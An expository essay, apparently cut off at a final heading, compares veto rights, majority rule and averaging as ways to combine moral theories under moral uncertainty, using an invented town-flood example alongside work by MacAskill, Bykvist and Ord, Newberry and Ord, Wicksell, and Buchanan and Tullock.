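# Veto rights and minority protection in collective decision rules

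## Moral theories treated as voters

A collective decision rule turns the judgements of several voters into one choice. Under majority rule, the most familiar example, a bloc with more than half of the votes gets its way on every question, even when the losers find the outcome intolerable. A veto right guards against this by letting a voter, or a group of voters, strike out an option however many others support it. But if enough voters use their vetoes, the result is paralysis, in which either no option survives or the status quo (whatever happens if nobody chooses anything new) stands only because voters blocked every alternative. A rule that lowers the risk of intolerable outcomes for the minority tends to raise the risk of paralysis, and vice versa.

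The same conflict arises for a single decision-maker who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Over the past two decades, several philosophers have treated the theories that such a person partly believes as voters, and have combined them using voting rules, parliaments and bargaining models. They must then decide whether, and how often, a theory with little support should be able to block an act. Constitution-writers face much the same question about minorities, though the reasons for an answer differ.

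### The two failures

James Madison, defending the draft American constitution in 1787, warned in *Federalist* No. 10 of "the superior force of an interested and overbearing majority". He worried less about minority factions. Such a faction "may clog the administration", he wrote, but the majority can vote it down, whereas a majority faction can use the forms of popular government to sacrifice other citizens' rights. Alexis de Tocqueville made the phrase "tyranny of the majority" famous in *Democracy in America* (1835). He asked why anyone who fears giving one man unlimited power should be willing to give it to a majority. He added that a citizen wronged by the majority has nobody to appeal to, because the legislature, the executive, the police and the jury all answer to that same majority. John Stuart Mill, influenced by Tocqueville, took up the theme in *On Liberty* (1859). The usual remedies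 include entrenched constitutional clauses, supermajority requirements and second chambers, which let a minority block measures it could otherwise only delay.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) describe a case in which vetoes rule out every option. An automated moderation system must decide whether to take down a post containing the war photograph commonly called "Napalm Girl". Each option is marked favourable, unfavourable or neutral on three factors: the photograph shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is a historical document. Removal gets one mark of each kind, while leaving the post up gets one unfavourable mark and two favourable ones. If an option needs two favourable marks, only leaving the post up is permissible. If any unfavourable mark counts as a veto, neither option is permissible. For cases where nothing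 is permissible, Baum and Slavkovik mention choosing the least objectionable option, asking a human, or deferring. But deferring leaves the post up, which is one of the two vetoed options. Giving vetoes to whole theories or people, rather than to single factors, would create the same problem.

### Uncertainty about morality itself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to uncertainty about morally relevant facts. For example, people who know that a proposed dam will hold can still be unsure whether it is morally permissible for a town to evict families to build it.

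A person's credence in a theory is their degree of belief in it, from 0 to 100%. The score of an option under a theory, which philosophers call its choiceworthiness, is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing that option if the theory is correct. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of its scores, with each theory's credence as the weight. For credences p₁, p₂, … and scores s₁(A), s₂(A), …, it comes to

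p₁ · s₁(A) + p₂ · s₂(A) + …

Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Their more permissive Jesuit opponents would allow an action if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. In voting terms, the Jansenist position gives every theory with any credence an absolute veto, which is a right to strike out any option, any number of times, without override. The Jesuit position is close to a majority vote. A simpler modern proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to do what the theory in which one has most credence recommends.

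### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a less winner-takes-all arrangement in 2006 and published a short, informal sketch of it in 2009. Newberry and Ord developed it more fully in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade support, propose compromises and then vote, and the decision-maker does what the parliament decides.

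In their running case, Kira is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one on which the welfare of pigs also counts but that of clams is negligible, 10% in one on which all animals count, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. The menu offers pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. My Favourite Theory picks the pie, because she has the most credence in the human-welfare theory. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. In a parliament of a hundred delegates, however, sixty strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams, while nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think it most plausible that negotiations end with the curry. This is a judgement about how the talks would go, since the case includes no scores from which to derive the outcome.

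Proportional seats alone do not protect a minority. Newberry and Ord observe that under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, any group with more than half of the seats can dictate the outcome. Their remedy is to have delegates negotiate as if a lottery weighted by votes would decide the matter. They describe the moral parliament as a family of procedures, and other approaches fit inside it. My Favourite Theory is a parliament whose largest party has absolute power. Maximising expected choiceworthiness amounts to a parliament whose delegates honestly score every option, without deals, and adopt the one with the highest total. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the parliament completely may be roughly as hard as the problem of ideal governance. A complete specification would have to include who may veto what, and how often.

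### How a theory differs from a person

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) draw a close formal analogy between social choice and decisions under moral uncertainty. Theories take the place of individuals, scores take the place of individual utilities, and a rule for acting under moral uncertainty takes the place of a rule for social choice. Because theories do not all count equally, they weight each one by credence. A difference that is harder to handle is that some theories supply full numerical scores while others only rank the options, and one person may have credence in both kinds at once.

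Some other differences between theories and voters make the theorist's work easier. Voters may misreport their preferences to get a better result, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord set this worry aside for theories because the decision-maker already knows what each theory implies. The standard complaint that people with a veto will bluff therefore has no direct counterpart among theories.

Moral theories are harder to count than people because one theory can be divided into several versions. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten slightly different versions, and 10% in egoism. Under My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the theory with the highest credence, this person should act as an egoist, since each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. A rule that gave each theory one veto would have a similar defect, because redescribing one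 theory as ten would give it ten vetoes.

For minority protection, the most important difference between moral theories and human voters is that a theory has no welfare of its own. A person who loses every vote may lose a home, an income or a say in the laws they live under, and this unfairness is a large part of the complaint about majority tyranny. Nobody is worse off merely because a theory such as Kantian ethics is outvoted in someone's deliberation.

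A moral theory also cannot be paid to drop an objection, whereas a homeowner who objects to eviction may do so for a large enough sum. If an option looks better under a theory of individual rights once the homeowner has agreed to sell, that is because consent has changed the act; the theory has received nothing. The decision-maker can still make concessions across decisions, following one theory where its stakes are high and another elsewhere, but that is a single agent arranging their own conduct. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), who develop the bargaining analogy in detail in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, say that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical".

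### Reasons to protect a minority theory

If the losing theory itself suffers nothing, protecting it needs some other justification, and some philosophers think there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden the view that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the person's beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on their credence in moral theories. Harman argues that if this credence mattered, ignorance of basic morality would be an excuse, which she denies. On this view, people ought to follow the true theory however little credence they give it, so there is no reason to protect theories with low credence. Many others find the view implausible, because people have to decide somehow and have only their uncertain beliefs to go on. Treating theories as voters presupposes that these critics are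 right.

The simplest reason to heed a minority theory is that it may be true. The encyclopedia's example is a person who has 49% credence that animals of some species have moral standing, and who could very slightly benefit a human by massively harming those animals. On the more probable theory, the person should go ahead. That looks reckless, because the person thinks the act is almost as likely as not to be gravely wrong. The animals need protection here, and so does the agent's own chance of acting rightly. The argument weakens as credence in the minority theory falls, so it supports giving such a theory some weight but does not show that the weight should ever amount to a veto.

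A second argument appeals to compromise. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives the simplest numerical example. An agent has 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. Option A scores 10 under the first and −10 under the second, option C scores the reverse, and option B scores 9 under both. Following the favourite theory means choosing A, even though the agent is certain that B is nearly the best option and has 49% credence that A is terrible. B also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 9, compared with 0.2 for A and −0.2 for C.

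The same point holds when theories only rank the options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent but faces a crowd that will riot if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks a guilty verdict first, a retrial second and acquittal last. She has 34% credence in common-sense morality, which ranks the retrial first, acquittal second and the guilty verdict last, and 31% in a deontological theory, which ranks acquittal first, the retrial second and the guilty verdict last. The guilty verdict is the most likely to be best, but the retrial is certain to be at least second best, and they favour the retrial. Neither this case nor Lloyd's needs a veto to reach the compromise, since averaging is enough in Lloyd's and pairwise majority votes are enough in Julia's.

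Newberry and Ord extend the appeal to compromise to cases where averaging does not support it. They describe two options, each excellent under one theory and barely conscionable under the other, and report a strong intuition that neither is acceptable and that almost any middling option would be more appropriate. If the first option scores 10 and 1 under the two theories, the second 1 and 10, and a middling option 5 and 5, then one of the extremes has an expected choiceworthiness of at least 5.5 whatever the credences, and the middling option loses. Someone who still prefers the middling option therefore needs a reason to avoid very low scores beyond their effect on the average, and much of the dispute over vetoes is about whether such a reason exists.

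Lloyd offers a different intuition. A banker who plans to give away most of her earnings has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. Lloyd thinks it appropriate for her to split the money 60–40. He admits that people also spread their savings evenly over whatever funds a provider offers, which looks like a bias, but he replies that his intuition about the moral case survives reflection better. That is thin evidence, though the proposal is natural for things that can be divided, such as money, and harder to apply to a dam.

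The remaining reason is that a morally conscientious person cares more about serious wrongdoing than about minor wrongdoing, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord put it in a passage Lloyd quotes. Almost everyone in the debate who takes moral uncertainty seriously could accept this, and an ordinary average already gives a score of −9 nine times the weight of a score of −1. They could still disagree about whether the −9 should count for more than that, or rule the option out altogether. Severity can also be given too much influence. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. If claims of enormous stakes always bring more influence, a person who thinks this theory is almost certainly false could still have to live their whole life by it, a problem that philosophers call fanaticism.

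### The flood example

The rules can be compared using the same numbers in a fictitious case. A town floods regularly, and its council must choose among five options. The council is treated as a single decision-maker, so the percentages are its degrees of belief in each theory, not shares of council seats. It has 52% credence in Welfare, the theory that the best act is the one that does the most good in total. It has 24% in Priority, the theory that benefits to the worst off matter more than equal benefits to others, and 24% in Liberty, the theory that it is gravely wrong to coerce people or take what they own.

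| Option | Welfare (52%) | Priority (24%) | Liberty (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: compulsory relocation for a dam | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Q: voluntary buy-outs paid from taxes | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| R: a compulsory levy to rehouse the poorest | −3 | 8 | −6 |
| S: abolition of existing compulsory-purchase powers | −6 | −4 | 9 |
| N: leaving things as they are | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The scores are invented. Comparing them across theories requires assuming that a −6 under Priority is exactly as bad as a −6 under Liberty. This assumption is convenient for now, though some philosophers reject it.

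If the council acts on Welfare alone, or holds a vote in which the majority theory prevails, it chooses P and moves the families by force. Liberty's score for P is −9, but no score under Liberty, however low, would change that result. If instead any negative score blocks an option, all five are blocked: P and Q by Liberty, R by Welfare and Liberty, and S and N by Welfare and Priority. The council could not even permissibly leave things as they are. Q is the obvious compromise, since its lowest score is −1, but it sacrifices more than Lloyd's option B, which gave up one point out of ten under the leading theory. Moving from P to Q halves the score under Welfare, from 10 to 5, while adding one point under Priority and eight under Liberty.

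## The case for deciding without vetoes

Anyone who rejects vetoes has to accept that strong objections will sometimes be overruled. In the flood example, they must be willing to choose P, compulsory relocation for the dam, even though it scores −9 under Liberty. Two lines of work support this position. Voting theorists have proved that majority rule has attractive properties that veto rules lack, and some philosophers argue that a credence-weighted average already gives a serious objection as much influence as it deserves.

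### Two theorems about majority rule

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- Every possible pattern of votes produces a result, though the result may be a tie.
- Only the number of votes on each side matters, not who cast them (anonymity).
- Neither option has a built-in advantage (neutrality).
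- If an option is tied or ahead and a voter shifts towards it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

In the proof, anonymity means the result depends only on the two vote totals. Neutrality means equal totals must produce a tie, since otherwise one option would have an advantage. Positive responsiveness means one more vote for either side breaks the tie in its favor, and further votes for that side cannot undo the win. The larger side therefore always wins.

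Every veto breaks at least one of these conditions. If one named member can block a proposal, the result depends on who casts which vote. If any member can block a change, neutrality fails, because one vote is enough to keep the status quo while a change needs every vote. A committee could restore neutrality by letting any member block either option, but then a split vote would end in deadlock, and one more vote on either side would not break it. How much this counts against vetoes depends on how attractive the conditions are. Someone who thinks that moving families by force needs a stronger justification than leaving them alone will not want a neutral rule. May's framework also records only which option each voter prefers, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

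The second theorem states that majority rule gives a voter the best chance of getting her way when she doesn't yet know which proposals will come up. The political scientist Douglas Rae argued for this, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. The result assumes that each voter is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, independently of the others.

Under majority rule, a member of a five-person committee gets her way whenever at least two of the other four agree with her. That happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations of their votes, or 68.75% of the time. If change instead requires unanimity, her veto blocks every change she dislikes, but she gets a change she wants only when all four others also vote for it, which happens once in 16 times. Since she votes each way half the time, her overall chance of getting her way is 17/32, or about 53.1%.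 Requiring four votes out of five gives 62.5%.

No rule can beat majority rule on the average share of members who get their way, because siding with the larger camp in any vote satisfies more people than siding with the smaller one. This holds even if some members always vote together. The assumption of equal and independent chances is needed only to extend the result from the average to each member's own likelihood of getting their way.

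Rae's measure counts every win as equally valuable. Krishna and Morgan (2015), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, allow for strength of feeling. They show that in large elections where voting is voluntary and takes effort, majority rule maximises total welfare and no supermajority rule does. People who care more are more willing to make the effort, so turnout reflects how strongly people feel. A two-thirds requirement instead maximises a weighted total in which the preferences of the favoured side count four times as much. Bobkova (2024), in *The Optimality of Majority Rule*, models voters who choose what information to acquire, and finds that a simple majority is the only quota that maximises their expected utility in advance. Neither result applies directly to moral theories, because there is no turnout or choice of information to reflect the stakes, so the decision-maker has to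 specify them.

Majority rule also needs an additional rule when there are more than two options. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a manager choosing among three job candidates divides his credence 30–30–40 among three moral views. Candidate B beats C by 60 to 40, C beats A by 70 to 30, and A beats B by 70 to 30, so every candidate loses to another. The flood example avoids such a cycle only because Welfare has 52% of the credence, which means P beats every other option head to head whatever the scores under Priority and Liberty.

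### My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option

My Favourite Theory is the simplest veto-free rule for a person with moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord count in its favour that it is easy to apply and never requires comparing scores across theories. In the flood example, it selects P.

The easier problems for My Favourite Theory concern ties. *Moral Uncertainty* describes John, who has 50% credence in a pro-choice view and 50% in a radical pro-life view. If he may act on either, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. The rule is also indifferent between two options that the favourite theory permits, even if one of them is wrong according to another theory. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, fix both problems. In their version, a person whose top theories are tied may not switch to the one they have just violated. If the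 favourite theory permits several options, the person uses the next most credible theory to choose between them.

It is harder to fix the rule's dependence on how theories are counted, which led the near-certain utilitarian in the previous section to act as an egoist. Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ, so almost any small difference creates a new theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply with the case of Tracy, who is 98% sure that benefits to the worse off matter more but unsure how much more. Her credence is spread over 98 versions of this view at 1% each, and the other 2% is in utilitarianism, which is therefore her favourite theory. She has to choose a less equal distribution that she is 98% sure is wrong. The same could happen to the council. If it distinguished three equally credible versions of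 Welfare, each would have about 17%, and the decision would pass to Priority or Liberty, whose top options are R and S.

My Favourite Option avoids this by adding up the credence of all the theories that permit each option and choosing the option most likely to be permissible. P has 52% however many versions of Welfare there are. It is also the closest counterpart to the Rae–Taylor theorem, because it maximises the chance of acting rightly in each decision, and it needs no assumption about independence.

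My Favourite Option ignores how wrong an act would be if it were wrong. In another case from *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan has three options for using a medicine and is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees has any moral value. The first option is permissible if their welfare has no value and extremely wrong if it has some. The second is the reverse, and the third, a compromise, is slightly wrong either way. My Favourite Option allows either of the first two but excludes the compromise, since Susan is certain that it is wrong. My Favourite Theory has the same implication. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that Susan should choose the compromise, which seems right.

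### Counting the stakes

Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted average of the scores, gives the council these figures:

| Option | Welfare's contribution | Priority's contribution | Liberty's contribution | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: compulsory relocation | 5.20 | 0.24 | −2.16 | 3.28 |
| Q: voluntary buy-outs | 2.60 | 0.48 | −0.24 | 2.84 |
| R: compulsory levy | −1.56 | 1.92 | −1.44 | −1.08 |
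| N: leaving things as they are | −1.04 | −0.72 | 0.00 | −1.76 |
| S: abolishing compulsory purchase | −3.12 | −0.96 | 2.16 | −1.92 |

P wins again, but this time the −9 under Liberty takes 2.16 points off its total, leaving it only 0.44 ahead of Q. If the −9 were −11, Q would win by 2.84 to 2.80. Q would also win if the council moved four points of credence from Welfare to Liberty.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that a good rule should trade credence against stakes. This gives minority views some protection, since a theory with little credence can prevail on the questions where most is at stake according to it. They illustrate the trade with Peter Singer's view that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. At the time of their book, it cost about $3,200 to save a child's life through charity. They think it would clearly be wrong to refuse to spend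 that sum even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child. If so, keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving it away if he is wrong, and 10% credence in his view is enough to make giving the appropriate choice. With a one-in-a-hundred chance the intuition is much shakier, so somebody with less than 1% credence in Singer's view can perhaps keep the money. Singer's view therefore prevails at 10% credence but perhaps not below 1%, and nobody has to decide in advance which views can block which choices.

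Their direct argument for the average is an analogy with ordinary uncertainty. A person who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7, even though the answer is a necessary truth, as moral truths are often taken to be. They also imagine Sophie, who is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens can experience or what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, and that would be strange.

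The analogy is a reason to reject vetoes, because people do not ordinarily refuse every act with a small chance of disaster, and giving each moral theory a veto would require something very like that. But the analogy does not settle how much weight a bad score should get. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are open to a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, provided that the same rule is right for ordinary risks. Someone could accept their whole argument and still think that 2.16 points is too small a deduction for P.

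For theories that only rank the options, they recommend the Borda rule. An option earns one point under a theory for each option ranked below it. The decision-maker multiplies each theory's points by their credence in that theory and adds up the results. In the flood example, Q beats P by 2.76 points to 2.56, because no theory ranks Q lower than third, while Liberty ranks P last. A rule can therefore reach the compromise without giving anyone a veto. But the result is fragile, because if the council removes R, a losing option, P beats Q by 2.04 to 2.00.

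MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord know that the Borda rule is sensitive to the list of options, but they think that its main competitors, which always choose an option that beats every other head to head if there is one, have a worse fault. Under those rules, becoming more confident in a theory can lead someone to choose an option that the theory ranks lower. In their example, a military commander raises her credence in a strict theory about killing civilians from 1/16 to 1/4. Under a standard method of this kind, her choice moves from the option that the strict theory ranks second to the one it ranks third.

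### Permanent minorities

People who lose every vote have little reason to be reassured by the Rae–Taylor theorem, which concerns how often members get their way on average. Suppose the committee of five consists of a bloc of three and a bloc of two that disagree about everything, and each bloc is equally likely to be the one that wants a change. Under majority rule, the three always get their way and the two never do. The average is 60%, the highest any rule can achieve when the votes split three to two. Requiring unanimity treats the blocs equally by blocking every change. Each member then gets her way half the time, whenever she opposes the change.

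Correlated preferences can weaken the case for majority rule even when nobody knows in advance who will lose. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) compares rules that treat all voters alike and give nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. Majority rule is often the best of these for everyone, but when preferences are correlated, another is sometimes better for every voter. All voters in the model start with the same prospects, so everyone would have a reason to agree to the better rule. A permanent majority is a harder case because its members have no such reason.

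One reply is that few majorities are permanent. The political scientist Anthony McGann points out that when a legislature decides many issues, the losers can usually split the winning coalition by offering some of its members a better deal. He adds that supermajority rules protect the status quo rather than any particular minority. Ben Saunders agrees that majority rule may protect minorities better than supermajority rules do, but he doubts that it does much for the smallest ones. The reply also fails where one bloc has more than half the votes and stays together on every issue. Welfare is such a bloc in the flood example, since Priority and Liberty together have only 48% and could not change the result by allying.

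The complaint about unfairness does not apply to moral theories, since being outvoted does not harm a theory, but the decision-maker still takes a concentrated risk. A council that follows Welfare on every question has a 52% chance of acting rightly each time, but these chances are not independent. If Welfare is false, the council may act wrongly in every case where the theories conflict.

Expected choiceworthiness does better here. Suppose the council next considers seizing a private garden to widen a footpath. The seizure scores 1 under Welfare, 0 under Priority and −6 under Liberty, and leaving the garden alone scores 0 under all three. Majority rule approves the seizure, but its weighted average is −0.92, so the council leaves the garden alone. The average goes against Liberty on the dam but not on the garden because much more is at stake for Welfare in the dam case. A theory that conflicted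 with Welfare on every question, but never with much at stake, would still be overruled every time, and defenders of the average would say that it should be.

### Fanaticism

Counting stakes also gives great influence to any theory with extreme enough scores. Suppose the council has 1% credence in a fourth theory, on which damming a river is a sacrilege with a score of −1,000 and every other option scores 0. If the other credences shrink in proportion, P falls from 3.28 to about −6.8 and Q wins, so a theory that the council considers almost certainly false has an effective veto over the dam.

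Infinite scores make the veto absolute. In *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, and no finite benefit can make up for an infinite loss. But Doug should presumably also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. For almost any option, real decision-makers have some credence in theories on which it is infinitely good and in others on which it is infinitely bad. Its expected choiceworthiness is then undefined, so the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which was supposed to avoid paralysis, recommends nothing.

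The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting the low-credence theory's verdict or giving such theories at most infinitesimal credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both options. They think it overconfident to dismiss absolute prohibitions so completely when philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have accepted some. Their main reply is that ordinary uncertainty raises the same problem, since nobody should be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. A solution for ordinary uncertainty will probably work for moral theories too. They also suggest treating an absolutist theory as a mere ranking of the options. The Borda rule then applies, and the theory has influence only in proportion to its credence.

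Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) formally defined the problem in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* and compared several alternatives to the average. They call a rule k-fanatical if, for any initial set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories with a combined credence of at most k that then dictate the ranking. Their example is a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. Utilitarianism, with 99% credence, assigns −1 to the left room and −2 to the right. A deontological theory, with 1% credence, assigns them −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right because of the theory with 1% credence.

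Expected choiceworthiness is provably k-fanatical for every k, however small. So is maximin, which chooses the option whose lowest score is highest, because it ignores credence. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores, up to a chosen share of the credence at each end, so it resists domination by theories whose credence does not exceed that share. The weighted median, which is the middle score once each theory is weighted by its credence, is not fanatical at all. The trimmed mean and the weighted median both send the robot to the left room.

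In the flood example, maximin selects Q, whose lowest score is only −1. A trimmed mean that discards up to 25% at each end removes the −9 under Liberty and so increases P's lead over Q. Each option's weighted median is its score under Welfare, so P wins by 10 to 5. Szabo and colleagues concede that the median ignores all other theories whenever one has more than half of the credence, and they tentatively favour moderate trimming. But such a rule cannot distinguish a fanatical theory from a moderate one with a serious objection. Liberty, at 24%, is hardly a fringe view, yet 25% trimming discards its score whenever that score is the lowest.

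Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines whether solutions from ordinary decision theory can protect the average from fanaticism. One candidate is to cap the scores. Baker considers a function that leaves small scores almost unchanged but never goes above 100 or below −100. This stops a theory with 0.001% credence from winning by assigning a million points to an option. But suppose one theory has 49% credence and assigns 100,000 to its preferred option, while another has 51% and assigns 10,000 to a different one. After capping, both scores are about 100, so the theory with 51% wins even though ten times as much is at stake according to the other. A cap tight enough to stop fanatical theories can therefore also remove the protection that counting stakes gave to a large minority.

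Deciding whether to cap the scores also leads to a regress. Someone who is unsure must choose between two rules, and the uncapped rule implies that the stakes of this choice may themselves be enormous or infinite. Capping the scores anyway ignores that rule, and Baker thinks this needs an argument.

Another option is to exclude theories that one knows to be false. Baker doubts that anyone knows every high-stakes theory to be false. Absolute prohibitions may be correct, and so may longtermism, the view that effects on the far future make many present choices enormously important. Any ordinary theory also has amplified versions, which recommend the same acts for the same reasons but multiply the stakes, and it is hard to see what evidence could rule all of them out. Baker also argues that rescaling each theory's scores to a common spread prevents fanaticism only by making the rule insensitive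 to stakes.

Baker concludes that expected choiceworthiness looks much less plausible when compared with rules that are not fanatical. This is awkward for a council worried about Liberty's objection, because three non-fanatical rules, My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the weighted median, all choose the dam regardless of its score under Liberty.

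## The case for giving everyone a veto

An absolute veto would change the result of the flood example. Suppose only Liberty has one, and the council uses it against any option that scores −5 or worse under Liberty. This removes P (the compulsory relocation, at −9) and R (the compulsory levy, at −6). Of the three options left, Q, the voluntary buy-outs, is the best under Welfare, so the council chooses Q even though it still gives Welfare 52% of its credence. Expected choiceworthiness falls only from 3.28 to 2.84, and no family is forced to leave its home.

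To use the veto, the council only needs to know which acts are seriously wrong according to Liberty. It does not have to compare scores across theories or weigh Liberty's objection against the good the dam would do. The result would be the same if the council had 4% credence in Liberty instead of 24%.

Q also wins if all three theories have the same veto. S, the abolition of compulsory purchase, is now vetoed because it scores −6 under Welfare, which leaves only Q and N. Any cut-off from −9 to −2 gives the same result. At −10 no option is vetoed and P wins, while at −1 every option is vetoed. The example favours vetoes because it includes a compromise that no theory scores very low.

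Most defences of a veto for everyone come from economics and politics, where the voters are people with something to lose.

### Taxes that everyone accepts

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued for near-unanimity on public spending in an 1896 essay, "A New Principle of Just Taxation". He thought it "a blatant injustice" to make someone pay towards an activity that does nothing for him or even harms him (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, connects the proposal to the rest of Wicksell's economics. In a market nobody pays more for a thing than he believes it is worth, and Wicksell wanted the same to be true of taxes. He therefore proposed that parliament vote on each project together with the taxes to fund it, and adopt the package only if everyone agreed.

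Suppose a bridge costs 99 and is worth 60, 30 and 20 to three groups of taxpayers. If each group pays 33, two of them lose and a majority rejects the bridge, although it is worth 110 in total. If the groups pay 54, 27 and 18 instead, all three gain and can vote for it. A second bridge also costs 99 but is worth 40, 40 and nothing to the three groups. With equal taxes, a majority approves it, although it is worth only 80 in total. No division of the cost would win the consent of all three groups, so a unanimity rule stops it.

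Wicksell concluded that if a project is worth more than it costs, there is always, at least in theory, some way to divide the cost that everyone could accept. He took parliament's failure to find one as proof, and the only possible proof, that the project is not worthwhile. He also expected his rule to expand what the state does, because he thought much of the opposition to useful public institutions came from people afraid of paying more than they had agreed to.

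According to the biographical entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, Wicksell would settle for three quarters or seven eighths instead of strict unanimity, because satisfying every last member would take too much effort. Thomas adds that he counted obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice. He also favoured confiscatory inheritance taxes to level people's opportunities. This matters because a rule of consent starts from what people already own, and anyone who thinks those holdings are unjust has little reason to accept the rule.

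Wicksell's proof does not carry over to moral theories, because it depends on redistributing costs until everyone gains, and a theory cannot receive compensation. Even if no version of compulsory relocation is acceptable under Liberty, the dam might still do more good than harm. But requiring consent gives the council a reason to look for better options, since it has to come up with something like Q when it might otherwise have outvoted Liberty and stopped at P.

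### How many people should have to agree

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned Wicksell's idea into a general theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a rule for her group before she knows which decisions will come up. She considers two kinds of cost when deciding how many members must agree before the group can act.

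External costs are what a member expects to lose through decisions that go against her. They are highest if any one member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a town where any resident can order repairs to their own street at the general expense, so the town spends far too much on streets. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and are zero under unanimity, because she can block anything that would harm her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number who must agree, and very steeply near unanimity, when any member can hold out for payment. The best rule is the one with the lowest total of external and decision costs.

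Buchanan and Tullock draw the two curves without putting numbers on them, but a simple invented case shows how the trade-off works. Let there be ten voters, of whom k must agree. The external cost is w(10−k)² and the decision cost is k², where a higher w means that bad decisions do more damage. The total costs are as follows:

| Voters who must agree (k) | Voters needed to block | Total cost, w = 1 | Total cost, w = 2 | Total cost, w = 9 |
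|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | **50** | 75 | 250 |
| 6 | 5 | 52 | 68 | 180 |
| 7 | 4 | 58 | **67** | 130 |
| 8 | 3 | 68 | 72 | 100 |
| 9 | 2 | 82 | 83 | **90** |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If k, the number of votes needed to pass a proposal, could take any value, the total would be lowest at k = 10w/(1+w). For w = 1, 2 and 9, this gives 5, about 6.7 and 9, and the best whole numbers are 5, 7 and 9. As bad decisions become more damaging, the number of voters needed to block a proposal therefore falls from six to four to two. Giving every voter a veto is best only if w is above 19, and a simple majority of six is best only if w is between about 1.2 and 1.9.

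The narrow range for a simple majority fits one of Buchanan and Tullock's main conclusions, that majority rule has no special standing, and they see little reason to prefer 51% to 49%. They also think a sensible group would use several rules, depending on the decision. For policing, fire safety or schooling, a person might accept a fairly low voting threshold, because failing to act together also does harm. For decisions that change people's rights or confiscate their property, she would want something close to unanimity. Forcing families to move for a dam is clearly a decision of this second kind.

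In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe decision costs as the only rational economic justification for requiring less than unanimity. This explains why they reach a different result from Rae and Taylor, whose theorem favours majority rule. Rae and Taylor assume that a voter loses as much when the group rejects a change she wants as when it adopts one she opposes. Buchanan and Tullock's external costs include only the costs that the group's actions impose on her. They count a blocked improvement as a decision cost, because it results from people failing to strike a bargain.

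For a person with moral uncertainty, most of the ordinary decision costs disappear, because moral theories don't need to bargain. But the council still loses the good it could have done through the acts it blocks, such as protecting poor families from the next flood. Without that loss, unanimity would always be best. The loss grows as more theories gain a veto, at a rate that depends on the options and the theories, so the model alone cannot show that every theory should have one.

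The model also assumes that the chooser expects to win some decisions and lose others. Buchanan and Tullock accept that the model has little relevance to a society split by class, race or religion in which one group has a lasting advantage.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

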